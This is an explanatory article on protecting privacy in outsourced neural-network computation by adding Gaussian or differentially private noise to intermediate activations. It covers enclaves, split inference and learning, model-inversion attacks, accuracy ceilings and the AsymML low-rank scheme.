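# Gaussian noise on intermediate activations as a privacy defence in outsourced deep learning

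## Outsourced deep learning and what an intermediate activation reveals

Outsourced deep learning means training or running a neural network on someone else's hardware, usually graphics processors (GPUs) in a cloud provider's data centre. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, multiplies it by weights learned in training, typically applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. An array passed from one layer to the next is called an intermediate activation.

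People outsource deep learning because GPUs are fast and expensive. This exposes their data, or the activations the network computes from it, to whoever operates the machine. One defence is to add Gaussian noise to whatever leaves the owner's control. The noise hides the input, but it also corrupts the values the rest of the network uses, so the model makes more mistakes.

### Two ways of dividing the work

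In one arrangement, the trusted and untrusted hardware are in the same machine. The trusted part is a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from everything else on the computer, including the operating system. Intel's SGX and TDX are examples. A remote user can check which program is running in the TEE through remote attestation, in which the processor signs a hash of the code and the user verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

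The protection has limits. Most designs do not cover side channels, such as timing or power consumption, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that users must still trust the cloud provider to secure the hardware against physical attack. SecurityWeek reported one such attack, in which researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with a device placed between the processor and its memory.

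Running the whole network inside the enclave would avoid the exposure, but enclaves are slow. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) reported that an unprotected GPU has at least 50 times the throughput of an SGX enclave. Their system kept the non-linear functions in the enclave (about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, a standard image classifier), masked the inputs to the matrix multiplications, and ran those multiplications on a GPU beside it. Private inference then ran 4 to 11 times faster than in the enclave alone. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) applied the same division to language models on the newer TDX hardware and found it nearly twice as fast as the enclave alone.

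In the other arrangement, a network connection separates the two sides. A phone, camera or hospital computer runs the first few layers and sends the last activation it computes to a server, which runs the rest. This is called split inference, or collaborative inference, when the model is already trained, and split learning when it is being trained. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) gives an early description of split learning, in which a radiology centre computes up to a chosen "cut layer" and sends the output to a server. The server completes the forward pass, works backwards through its own layers to find how the error depends on the activation it received, and returns that gradient. The centre uses it to update the first layers.

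Split inference exposes one activation per input to the server, whereas pairing an enclave with a GPU exposes one for every layer the GPU computes. Transferring that many activations is practical only because the enclave and GPU share a machine. Slalom, for example, moved more than 50 megabytes between them to classify a single image with VGG16.

### What the operator sees and may already know

During inference, the operator of the untrusted server can read the activation of each input and, in the simplest layout, the prediction. Training exposes more information. If the server holds the final layers, the data owner must also send it the labels, so a hospital would send diagnoses along with its activations. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore proposed a U-shaped layout in which the data owner runs the last layers and keeps the labels, although activations and gradients still pass between the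 two sides.

In *LightSplit*, Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues (2026) cut ResNet-18, another standard image classifier, at a point where each small colour picture produces 64 maps of 8×8 numbers, or 4,096 values for an image that has only 3,072. Over 100 passes through the training set with five clients, the traffic came to 152.6 gigabytes, and the operator received an activation of every training image 100 times.

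The usual threat model is an "honest-but-curious" server, whose operator runs the agreed computation correctly but keeps the data it receives and tries to work out the input. Batan Arachchige and colleagues call this realistic because service providers care about their reputation. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) makes the same assumption for language models in split inference, where the server generates the reply and only the user's prompt remains to protect. Encrypting the connection does not help against such an adversary. Liu, Zhu and colleagues note in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2026) that encryption protects the activation in transit, but the danger lies in what the activation contains.

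Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker already knows. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) distinguishes three attackers. A white-box attacker has the weights of the first layers, a black-box attacker can only submit images and observe the resulting activations, and a third attacker cannot do even that. The white-box case is plausible because many companies deploy models that anyone can download.

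Attackers may also hold data that resemble the victim's, even loosely. In *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*, Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021) trained an attack on handwritten letters and used it to recover blurred but legible handwritten digits. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) found that 100 images were enough for an attacker with similar data to outperform one who had only the model. Niu, Ali and Avestimehr (2021), in *3LegRace*, assume a much stronger adversary for training beside an enclave, one who controls the operating system and all memory outside the enclave and has the model's weights and gradients, and perhaps the labels.

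Adding noise to activations differs from a better-known use of noise, which protects a finished model. Networks can memorise training records, and someone who obtains the weights may be able to extract them. The standard remedy is to limit the length of each record's gradient during training and add Gaussian noise to it, so that no single record can affect the weights much. *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data* (Hynes, Cheng and Song, 2018) applies this method inside an enclave, where outsiders cannot read the activations. The gradient noise is still necessary there because a customer later receives the trained model. Gradient noise does not protect a new photograph that a user sends to the trained model, since the photograph was never in the training set. Titcombe and colleagues warn that the noise they add to activations after training does not stop an attacker from extracting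 what the first layers have memorised.

### Why an activation resembles its input

An activation is not anonymous, even though it carries no name or file format. The first layer of an image classifier shows why. It is normally a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image. A 3×3 filter on a colour image multiplies 27 neighbouring values by fixed weights and adds them up to produce one number, then moves over by a pixel and repeats. The output is a map with the same layout as the image, in which an edge appears as a line of large values at the same place.

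Suppose the layer has 64 such filters and the picture measures 32×32 pixels. If the maps keep that size, the layer turns 3,072 input values into 65,536 outputs. Someone who knows the filters then has 65,536 linear equations in 3,072 unknowns, and in general the only solution is the picture. Information is lost only in later steps, such as the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and pooling, which merges neighbouring values.

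He and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 on a network with six convolutional layers. Using the network's weights, they recovered images from the first layer's output with a structural similarity of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. For the sixth layer's output, the similarity fell to 0.16 and the recovered images were hardly recognisable.

However, using a deeper layer does not reliably protect the input. Liu and colleagues accurately reconstructed images from the sixth and last layer of a vision transformer, which keeps a separate vector for each image patch at every layer. Batan Arachchige and colleagues similarly rebuilt users' prompts with about 80% accuracy from a language model's unmasked activations.

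### Noise, and why rank matters

To add Gaussian noise to an activation, the trusted side draws an independent random number for every entry, from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and adds it. About two thirds of the draws fall within σ of zero. Whether a given σ hides anything depends on how large the entries were to begin with, which is what the signal-to-noise ratio expresses:

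SNR = (mean squared value of the signal) / σ²

Engineers usually state the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, as 10·log₁₀(SNR). A ratio of 100 is 20 dB, and a ratio of 1, where signal and noise are equally strong, is 0 dB. If one network's activations are ten times as large as another's, its noise must have ten times the standard deviation σ to give the same ratio.

A single ratio for a whole activation can mislead because the signal is rarely spread evenly. The channels of an activation (the maps that its filters produce) tend to look alike, and singular value decomposition (SVD) can quantify this similarity. The activation is written as a matrix X with one row per channel and one column per pixel, and SVD expresses X as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. Each pattern is a single picture that the channels share in different proportions. The strengths are the singular values,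 and Niu and colleagues call the shared pictures principal channels.

Two channels of two pixels each, with values (5, 4) and (4, 5), form a matrix with singular values 9 and 1. The strong pattern contributes 4.5 to all four entries. The weak one contributes (0.5, −0.5) to the first channel and (−0.5, 0.5) to the second, and the two patterns add up to the original matrix exactly. The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, here 25 + 16 + 16 + 25 = 82, which always equals the sum of its squared singular values, here 81 + 1. The strong pattern therefore holds almost 99% of the energy. A matrix like this, in which a few patterns hold nearly all the energy, has low-rank structure. The sum of the strongest patterns is the low-rank part, and what remains is the residual.

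Gaussian noise with σ = 1, added to every entry, is equally strong in every direction. The signal-to-noise power ratio is therefore 1 (0 dB) for the weak pattern, the fine differences between the channels, and 81 (19 dB) for the strong pattern, their common picture. Noise as strong as the fine differences leaves the common picture almost unchanged. Hiding the common picture as well would require σ to be about nine times as large, and the fine differences would then be far below the noise.

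### Judging a reconstruction, and the two benchmarks

Researchers test a defence by attacking it and comparing the reconstructed image with the original. Four measures recur.

- Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared difference between corresponding pixels, and zero means identical images.
- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) restates the MSE in decibels, as 10·log₁₀(MAX²/MSE), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value. Higher is closer. The first-layer attack by He and colleagues reached 37.59 dB, a typical error of about 3 brightness levels out of 255. Their sixth-layer attack managed 13.38 dB, or about 55 levels.
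- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure, and runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for identical images.
- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained network and measures how far apart their activations lie. Lower is closer.

MSE and PSNR compare images pixel by pixel, so a perfect copy shifted one pixel to the left can score badly. *Privacy Partitioning* (2018) preferred SSIM for this reason and described it as highly consistent with human perception. However, the paper based this claim on tests of image quality, which don't measure whether a viewer can still tell who or what is in the picture. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) compared measures including SSIM and LPIPS with people's judgements of what a reconstruction gave away, and found only weak correlation. A low SSIM is therefore some evidence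 of privacy, but not proof.

The accuracy results come mostly from two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, and networks commonly take them in at 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 values each. Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Hynes and colleagues reported 92.4% on CIFAR-10 with one network and 71.0% on ImageNet with another, both without privacy noise. Those are 2018 figures for small networks, and larger ones have since done much better, but ImageNet is still the harder task. A model has to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog in it, so a defence that lowers accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10 may lower it a lot on ImageNet.

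Researchers have built on this starting point in several ways. Some choose σ to satisfy differential privacy, a formal limit on how far one record can change the probability of any output. Niu and colleagues keep the low-rank part inside the enclave and add noise only to the residual. Another group measures, in bits, how much information about the input gets through the noise. Tramèr and Boneh, and later Batan Arachchige and colleagues, use noise that the trusted side can subtract after the GPU finishes its computation. Others try to prove a minimum reconstruction error that holds whatever method the attacker uses.

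## Noise on the whole activation, calibrated to differential privacy

The most direct of these approaches adds noise to every entry of the activation, with σ large enough to satisfy differential privacy. The main argument for it is that differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn from the noisy activation, even one with the network's weights, unlimited computing power and millions of similar images. The limit is proven, so it also covers future attacks, whereas a defence that stops today's reconstruction attacks may fail against better ones.

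### The definition

Take a randomised procedure M, such as running the first three layers of a network and adding noise to the result. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give the usual definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′ and every set E of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

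Researchers call ε the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The slack δ allows for rare outputs that reveal more than ε permits. It is usually very small, such as 10⁻⁵.

The definition leaves open which inputs count as neighbours. In the original setting, a trusted curator holds many people's records and publishes a statistic, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. Outsourced inference has no trusted curator, because the user sends a single photograph or prompt straight to a server whose operator may be spying. Local differential privacy therefore treats that one input as the whole dataset, so any two inputs are neighbours. *DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) uses this form for text, so the noisy activation of one sentence must look much like that of any other.

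Suppose an attacker knows that the user sent either photograph A or photograph B and thinks them equally likely. If δ is zero, seeing the noisy activation can shift the odds to at most e^ε to 1. With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 to 1, so the attacker can be at most 73% sure. With ε = 10, it is about 22,000 to 1, so the attacker could be almost certain.

The guarantee also holds after any later processing of M's output, including by the server's remaining layers or a reconstruction attack, provided that processing does not use the input again. Transformers, the networks behind language models, can violate this condition because they have shortcuts that carry a layer's input around the layer and add it back afterwards. When Du and colleagues added noise after the first attention layer of the language model BERT, they had to remove the shortcut around that layer because it would have carried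 clean values past the noise.

### Calibrating the noise

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest distance by which the activation can move when one input replaces another. For a neural network this distance is hard to work out and may have no limit. Du and colleagues point out that the output of an attention layer can change arbitrarily after a slight change in the input. The usual solution is to impose a limit by clipping. The trusted side computes the norm ‖a‖ of the activation a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and replaces a with

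a / max(1, ‖a‖/C)

This leaves an activation alone if its norm is below a chosen bound C and otherwise shrinks it to norm C.

Two clipped activations can be at most 2C apart, when they point in opposite directions, so Δ = 2C if one input replaces another. Some analyses instead compare an input with its absence, represented as an array of zeros, which gives Δ = C. The second convention halves the noise for the same stated ε, so two privacy budgets are comparable only if they use the same convention.

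With Δ fixed, the classical Gaussian mechanism adds independent noise to every entry with

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The proof of this formula covers only values of ε below 1. Balle and Wang replaced it with an exact condition. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, Gaussian noise gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if and only if

Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

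A short numerical search finds the smallest σ that satisfies this condition for any ε. Balle and Wang call the result the analytic Gaussian mechanism. For small budgets, it needs less noise than the classical formula. With Δ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it needs σ = 3.73 instead of 4.84. For large budgets, the classical formula gives too little noise. At ε = 10, with the same Δ and δ, it gives σ = 0.48, slightly below the required 0.50.

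These noise levels are large compared with the values they protect. When an array of 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, is clipped to norm 1, its typical entry is 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. Noise with σ = 4.84 is about 270 times larger, a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly −49 dB. Changing the clipping norm C doesn't improve this ratio, because the noise and the clipped signal scale together.

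The noise also hides low-rank structure. Even if all of the array's energy lies in a single pattern, that pattern has norm 1, while the noise in its direction has a standard deviation of 4.84. In the earlier two-channel example, noise as strong as the channels' fine differences left their common picture almost untouched, but noise calibrated to the full norm hides both the picture and the differences.

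Raising ε reduces the noise slowly, and at ε = 10 it is still 28 times the typical entry. Balle and Wang also proved that σ cannot fall below Δ/√(2ε) for any δ of practical interest. By that bound, noise on this array can match the typical entry only once ε exceeds about 1,500, and a factor of e^1,500 does not meaningfully limit an attacker.

The server can try to remove the noise, since it may know the distribution the noise was drawn from. If the true entries are independent normal values with mean zero and standard deviation w, the best estimate multiplies each noisy entry by w²/(w² + σ²). In the example that factor is about 1/72,000, so the estimated entries are almost all close to zero. A server that knows which patterns are common can do better by discarding noise that lies outside them. An attacker can use the same method, but ε limits what either can recover.

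### A ceiling on accuracy

That last point is also the most serious objection to this approach. The server computes its prediction from the noisy activation, so the guarantee restricts the classifier as much as the attacker. The classifier has to tell a photograph of a cat from a photograph of a lorry, and local differential privacy makes the two hard to tell apart.

The size of the restriction follows from the definition. Suppose there are K equally common classes. If the server answers "cat" with probability p for some photograph of a cat, it must also answer "cat" with probability of at least about p/e^ε for a photograph of anything else. These wrong answers take up probability that right answers would need. Adding them up over all the classes gives

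accuracy ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

apart from a correction no larger than δ. With ten classes the ceiling is 23% at ε = 1, 45% at ε = 2 and 94% at ε = 5. With a thousand classes, as in ImageNet, it is still only 13% at ε = 5. No network design or training method can beat it as long as the prediction comes from the noisy activation alone. A system can escape it if the user's device does some of the work after the server has replied, using what it knows about the input.

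The ceiling is also a quick check on published privacy budgets. If a paper reports higher accuracy than its ε allows, its ε must describe a weaker guarantee than one that covers replacing one whole input with another.

### Early tests on images and heart signals

In *Not Just Privacy*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) presented their system as the first to use differential privacy for inference instead of training. A phone runs three layers of a network and a cloud server runs the rest. The phone first sets randomly chosen input values to zero, 5% or 10% of them depending on the dataset. It then limits the largest entry of the activation to a bound B and adds Laplace noise, which can achieve δ = 0. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian.

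The reported accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was 98.16%, compared with 98.21% for a network that received the raw images. On CIFAR-10 it was 79.52%, compared with 87.42%. These results depended on training the server's layers with noisy examples. Without that training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 32.73%.

The stated budgets ran from 0.7, for MNIST, to 9.8. At ε = 0.7, accuracy on a ten-class problem cannot exceed about 18%, so this budget cannot cover the exchange of one digit for another. This is partly because Wang and colleagues define neighbouring inputs as ones that differ in "one data item". Their bound also limits the change in only a single entry of the activation, whereas Laplace noise requires a limit on the sum of the changes over all entries. For a whole image, the true budget could be larger by a factor equal to the number of entries in the activation.

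Ryu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference for IoT?*, then tested the same scheme against the white-box attack of He and colleagues, which searches for a smooth image whose activation matches the observed one. They tried four collections of small images, three places to cut the network and privacy budgets from 0.1 to 5,000. For each collection, they found the largest budget at which the reconstructions still showed nothing recognisable and measured how much the noise reduced accuracy at that budget. The 2024 journal version gives the same average losses.

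| Dataset | Content | Largest budget that stopped the attack | Average accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | house numbers | 200 | 0.476% |
| GTSRB | traffic signs | 200 | 2.066% |
| STL-10 | animals and vehicles | 500 | 5.021% |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 500 | 12.454% |

On CIFAR-10 the network was almost useless at budgets below 50. Even at 5,000, where the attack succeeded, the noise reduced accuracy by between 8% and 16% of its original value. Ryu and colleagues suggest that noise does more harm when images within a class vary a lot, as birds in CIFAR-10 do compared with speed-limit signs. They judged this variation by eye and left a proof to future work.

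Ryu and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is usable in this setting, but their results are better evidence for the noise than for the formal guarantee. At ε = 200 the formal limit on the attacker's odds is e^200, a number with 87 digits, and the scheme has the same one-entry bound as before. The images were safe because one particular attack failed against the noise. A stronger attack might do better, and differential privacy was meant to rule that out.

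Results on medical signals were more discouraging. In *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to classify heartbeats from electrocardiogram (ECG) recordings. Some channels of the second layer's output, when plotted, looked much like the original trace. The most revealing channels had a distance correlation of 0.89 with the original, where 0 means independent and 1 means fully dependent. Moving the cut from the second layer to the eighth only reduced this to 0.69. Laplace noise at ε = 1 protected every channel but lowered accuracy from 98.9% to about 50%. At ε = 10, accuracy was roughly 90%, according to Titcombe and colleagues. Abuadbba and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy unacceptable.

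Titcombe and colleagues had more success with handwritten digits, which are simple enough to classify even with a good deal of noise. They found that a noise scale of 1.0 destroyed the reconstructions with little effect on the classifier. But they chose the scale directly, without calculating a privacy budget, so their result comes with no differential privacy guarantee.

All of these experiments used Laplace noise. In *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2023) used the Gaussian mechanism with five data owners who trained a digit classifier together. Accuracy was 99.2% without noise and averaged about 73.4% with ε = 2 for everyone. When only one of the five asked for noise, that participant's accuracy dropped to 66.3% while the others kept 98.8%, because the server's layers had been trained mostly on clean activations.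 A hospital with stricter privacy rules than its partners would therefore get the lowest accuracy.

The method remains in use despite these drawbacks. *Guarding the Middle* (2026) applies the Gaussian mechanism to split learning with many clients. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) describes adding noise to transmitted activations as a widely adopted method that inevitably reduces accuracy.

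### Protecting only nearby inputs

One response to the cost is to ask for less. A user may not need a message about a Tuesday appointment to be indistinguishable from every other possible message. It may be enough that the server cannot tell whether the appointment is on Tuesday or Wednesday. Metric differential privacy formalises this idea by letting the protection weaken with distance. For a distance d between inputs and a parameter η, it requires

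P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(η·d(x, x′)) · P[M(x′) = y]

for every output y, where P stands for a probability density if the outputs are continuous. With η = 10, two inputs at distance 0.1 can differ in probability by a factor of at most 2.7. For inputs at distance 2 the limit is about 485 million, which is hardly a limit at all.

Language models suit this definition because their first step turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with similar meanings tend to have embeddings close together. In *Split-and-Denoise* (Mai, Yan and colleagues, 2023), the user's device looks up the embeddings and adds noise z with probability density proportional to e^(−η‖z‖). To draw z, the device picks a random direction and then a random length, which averages the number of dimensions divided by η. The guarantee holds because moving the input from x to x′ changes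 the length of the noise needed to reach a given y by at most the distance between x and x′.

The parameter η is hard to interpret without knowing the model, because each model spaces its embeddings differently. Mai and colleagues estimated how much information the noisy embeddings carried about the originals. Their estimate was close to zero for η up to 50 with BERT and up to 10 with GPT-2, but only up to 0.1 with T5, another language model.

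Their second idea was to let the user recover some of the accuracy lost to the noise. The server computes on the noisy embeddings and returns its result. The user's device then passes that result and the exact noise it added through a small correction network. The server never learns the noise, so it can't make this correction as well. The accuracy ceiling for predictions made from the noisy data alone does not apply to the corrected result, because the device also uses the noise itself.

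Accuracy losses averaged 4.31% for BERT models, 4.48% for T5 and 5.25% for GPT-2. With BERT-base and η = 100, the method scored 0.675 on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, where guessing scores 0.5 and earlier methods reached at most 0.535. Attackers who looked up the nearest token to each noisy embedding identified fewer than 1% of BERT's tokens for η up to 500. However, larger models lost more accuracy, and Mai and colleagues found that the method still needed to improve on models with several billion parameters. The correction network also grows with the main model, so the user has more to compute.

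### Noise on whole sentences

Du and colleagues kept the stricter guarantee, which covers replacing any sentence with any other. They scaled each sentence's activation to a fixed norm C, set the sensitivity Δ to 2C, and calibrated the noise with an extension of Balle and Wang's exact condition. They mainly tested BERT on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a task on which guessing is about 50% accurate and BERT without noise is 91.8% accurate. Accuracy depended heavily on where they added the noise.

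| Position of the noise | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 55.0% | 59.5% | 65.5% | 73.5% |
| Final output | 66.9% | 77.4% | 87.4% | 91.9% |

The final output does better partly because it is a single list of 768 numbers, whereas the input has one such list for every token. With the norm held fixed, each entry carries more signal when there are fewer of them. But to add noise there, the user's device must run all of BERT except the small layer that makes the decision, which leaves very little to outsource. Ryu and colleagues observed the opposite trend for images, where noise did less harm when the device ran fewer layers. They froze the device's layers and scaled each activation by its largest entry instead of its norm, so each finding may hold for the design it was tested on.

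Researchers disagree about whether ε = 8 is a useful guarantee, since it allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of almost 3,000 between two inputs. Du and colleagues argue that budgets of this size are normal for data with so many dimensions, and they support this with results from attacks. Their noise cut the success of attempts to recover the text by up to 88 percentage points, and of attempts to infer a sensitive attribute, such as who wrote it, by about 41 points on average. As one would expect, noise on the training gradients did nothing to prevent text recovery.

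Much of the newer work on language models protects one token at a time. Batan Arachchige and colleagues call two prompts neighbours if they differ in a single token, and set Δ to the largest distance between any two token embeddings. They express the guarantee as Gaussian differential privacy, which replaces ε and δ with a single number, often written μ. Telling two neighbouring inputs apart is then at least as hard as telling a normal variable with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. Noise with σ = Δ/μ achieves this. The guarantee is weaker for longer passages. If two prompts differ in 100 tokens, the distance between them can be ten times as large, and so can μ, which means that noise that hides a name well may not hide the subject of a long letter.

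Gaussian noise may not be the best choice even for this purpose. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) replaces it with stochastic quantisation, which rounds values at random to one of a few levels, so that the rounding itself provides the privacy. On Qwen2.5-7B, quantisation kept the embeddings closer to the originals than Gaussian noise did at the same μ, and the model predicted text better. The method also reduced each embedding from 3,584 numbers to 112.

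Researchers also disagree about whether the noise should be equally strong in every direction. Du and colleagues proved that the differential privacy guarantee depends only on the direction with the least noise. Extra noise in other directions doesn't strengthen it, so equal noise meets a given privacy budget with the least total noise. *What Does the Server See?* measures reconstruction error instead, and finds that noise aligned with carefully chosen directions causes much larger errors than equal noise of the same total size. These results can both be true because differential privacy has to protect every pair of inputs, including pairs that differ only in a direction in which real data rarely vary, while a reconstruction attack only has to work on the data people actually send.

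## Keeping the low-rank part private and adding noise only to the residual: AsymML

Noise calibrated to a whole activation has to be strong, because its standard deviation σ grows with the sensitivity. AsymML reduces the sensitivity by keeping the low-rank part of each activation in the enclave and sending the GPU only the weak residual, with noise added.

Niu, Ali and Avestimehr (2021), in *AsymML*, estimated how much the residual leaks and tried adding small amounts of noise to it. Niu and colleagues' 2022 version, *3LegRace*, added a differential privacy guarantee. The system can train networks as well as run them. Slalom can only run them, because its enclave has to compute in advance how the weights will transform its mask, and training changes the weights at every step.

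### One layer, step by step

A convolutional layer receives an activation with N channels of H×W pixels. AsymML handles it in five steps.

1. The enclave flattens the activation into a matrix X with N rows and H·W columns, and splits X into a low-rank part and a residual.
2. It adds Gaussian noise to the residual and sends the result to the GPU.
3. The GPU convolves the noisy residual with the layer's filters, while the enclave convolves the low-rank part with the same filters.
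4. The GPU returns its output, and the enclave adds the two outputs together.
5. The enclave applies ReLU and any pooling, then splits the result again for the next layer.

In symbols, the singular value decomposition of X is

X = s₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_N·u_Nv_Nᵀ

Each s is a singular value, each v is a flattened principal channel, and the entries of u give that principal channel's weight in each of the N original channels. The first r terms form the low-rank part X_T (T for trusted), and the residual is X_U = X − X_T.

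Convolution is linear, so convolving the two parts separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as convolving X. For example, a 1×1 filter that doubles the first channel and subtracts the second turns the earlier matrix, with channels (5, 4) and (4, 5), into (6, 3). The low-rank part is 4.5 everywhere, so the enclave computes (4.5, 4.5). The GPU works on the residual, with channels (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and gets (1.5, −1.5). The two outputs add up to (6, 3).

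ReLU is not linear. Applying it to 3 + (−5) gives 0, but applying it to 3 and −5 separately and adding the results gives 3. The enclave therefore has to merge the outputs before applying ReLU, so data must cross between the enclave and the GPU at every convolutional layer.

The enclave's share of the convolution is cheap because it can combine the filters first. Write P_p for principal channel p, a_jp for its share in original channel j, and W_ij for the filter that connects input channel j to output channel i. Output channel i of the low-rank part is then

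Y_i = Σ_p (Σ_j a_jp·W_ij) ⊛ P_p, with p running from 1 to r

where ⊛ stands for convolution. The inner sum involves only small filters, and the enclave convolves r pictures where the original layer would convolve N. If r is a sixteenth of N, it does roughly a sixteenth of the multiplications. The GPU saves nothing, since the residual has as many channels as the original. The enclave's memory use does not fall in the same proportion either, because ReLU and pooling need the full-sized activation.

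Without noise, the merged output is exactly what the original network would compute. With noise z on the residual, the merged output also contains z convolved with the filters, and this error propagates through the later layers. The enclave generated z, so it could in principle subtract the error, but it would first have to convolve z with the current weights, which takes as much computation as the full convolution it handed to the GPU.

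### Finding the principal channels cheaply

An exact decomposition of every activation would be too slow for the enclave. Niu and colleagues put its cost at the order of NH²W² + N²HW operations and replaced it with an approximation that takes the order of rNHW. It extracts one pattern at a time. Starting from a guess v, the enclave repeats two updates,

u = Xv / ‖v‖² and v = Xᵀu / ‖u‖²

and then subtracts uvᵀ from X and looks for the next pattern in what is left. Each update finds the best u for the current v, or the best v for the current u. The patterns need not be at right angles to one another, as they would be in a true singular value decomposition.

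The two-channel matrix has an energy of 82, and the best single pattern leaves a residual energy of 1. Starting from the poor guess v = (1, 0), one round of updates leaves 1.98, and a second leaves 1.0002. Niu and colleagues found that one or two rounds were typically enough on real activations when the updates started from channels the network had computed in the preceding layer. In VGG-16 with random weights, the approximate patterns held almost as much energy as the exact ones after the first and second convolutional layers.

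A bad approximation leaves more of the activation in the residual, which exposes more to the GPU or requires more noise. It does not by itself make the network less accurate, because X_T and X_U still add up to X.

### The backward pass

Training also has to work out how the error depends on the weights. Suppose a layer has received G, the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the filter W_ij comes from convolving input channel j with G_i, so it splits in the same way as the forward pass:

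gradient of W_ij = Σ_p a_jp·(P_p ⊛ G_i) + X_U,j ⊛ G_i

The enclave computes the sum over the r principal channels, and the GPU computes the last term, which uses channel j of the residual. The enclave then sends its part to the GPU, which adds the two and updates the weights.

The layer must also pass a gradient back to the layer before it. That calculation uses G and the weights but not the activation, so AsymML runs it entirely on the GPU. Niu and Avestimehr (2021) argued in *AsymmetricML*, an earlier workshop paper, that this step "usually will not reveal information" about the input. The later preprint supports this with an estimate that, in the first convolutional layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient with respect to the input carried less than 2% of the information in the input.

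That figure warrants caution. ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input is negative, so in a plain convolution followed by ReLU, G is zero at those positions. The GPU needs G for its share of the work, and its operator can therefore see where each filter responded positively to each image. In an early layer, this map can trace the outlines of objects. Noise on the residual does not hide the map, because the enclave computes ReLU from the merged output and returns the gradient without noise.

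### How many channels to keep

The choice of r sets the balance between privacy and speed. Niu and colleagues base it on a quantity they call SVD-channel entropy. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, so that the results s̄₁, s̄₂, … add up to 1. The entropy is

μ = −log₂(s̄₁² + s̄₂² + … + s̄_N²)

The value of μ is 0 when a single pattern makes up the whole activation, and reaches its maximum, log₂N, when all N singular values are equal. So 2^μ acts as an effective count of channels, from 1 to N, and the rule is to keep that many, rounded up.

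If the singular values are 8, 4, 2 and 1, they add up to 15 and their squares add up to 85, so the sum of the squared normalised values is 85/225, or 0.378. This gives μ ≈ 1.40 and 2^μ ≈ 2.65, so the enclave keeps three channels, which hold 84/85 of the energy, or 98.8%.

Niu and colleagues prove that this rule keeps at least 97% of the energy if the singular values decay geometrically, meaning that each value is the same fraction b of the one before (one half in the example). The first r channels then hold a share (1 − b^(2r)) / (1 − b^(2N)) of the energy, and minimising this over b and N gives about 0.97.

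The guarantee fails without that assumption. For example, an activation with one singular value of 10 and 99 values of 1 has 2^μ ≈ 59.7, so the rule would keep 60 of the 100 channels, which hold only 80% of the energy. Unstructured texture or noise produces this kind of long, flat tail, so the theorem's usefulness depends on how closely the singular values of real activations follow a geometric curve.

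Natural images often do much better than the theorem requires. Niu's doctoral defence slides, *Striking the Balance*, give a three-channel example with singular values in the proportions 0.94, 0.05 and 0.007. Its entropy is 0.17, and rounding 2^0.17 up gives two channels, although the first alone holds 99.7% of the energy.

### Whether low rank survives the next layer

Images have low-rank structure because their colour channels are similar. AsymML also needs activations deeper in the network to have low-rank structure, or r would grow until the enclave did most of the computation. The table shows how each type of layer affects the number of principal channels needed.

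| Layer | Principal channels needed afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 convolution | no more than before | proof |
| 3×3 convolution | about twice as many | proved upper bound, with its size measured on images |
| Batch normalisation | at most one more | proof |
| Average pooling | no more than before | proof |
| ReLU | almost the same number | measurement |
| Max pooling | about the same or fewer | measurement |

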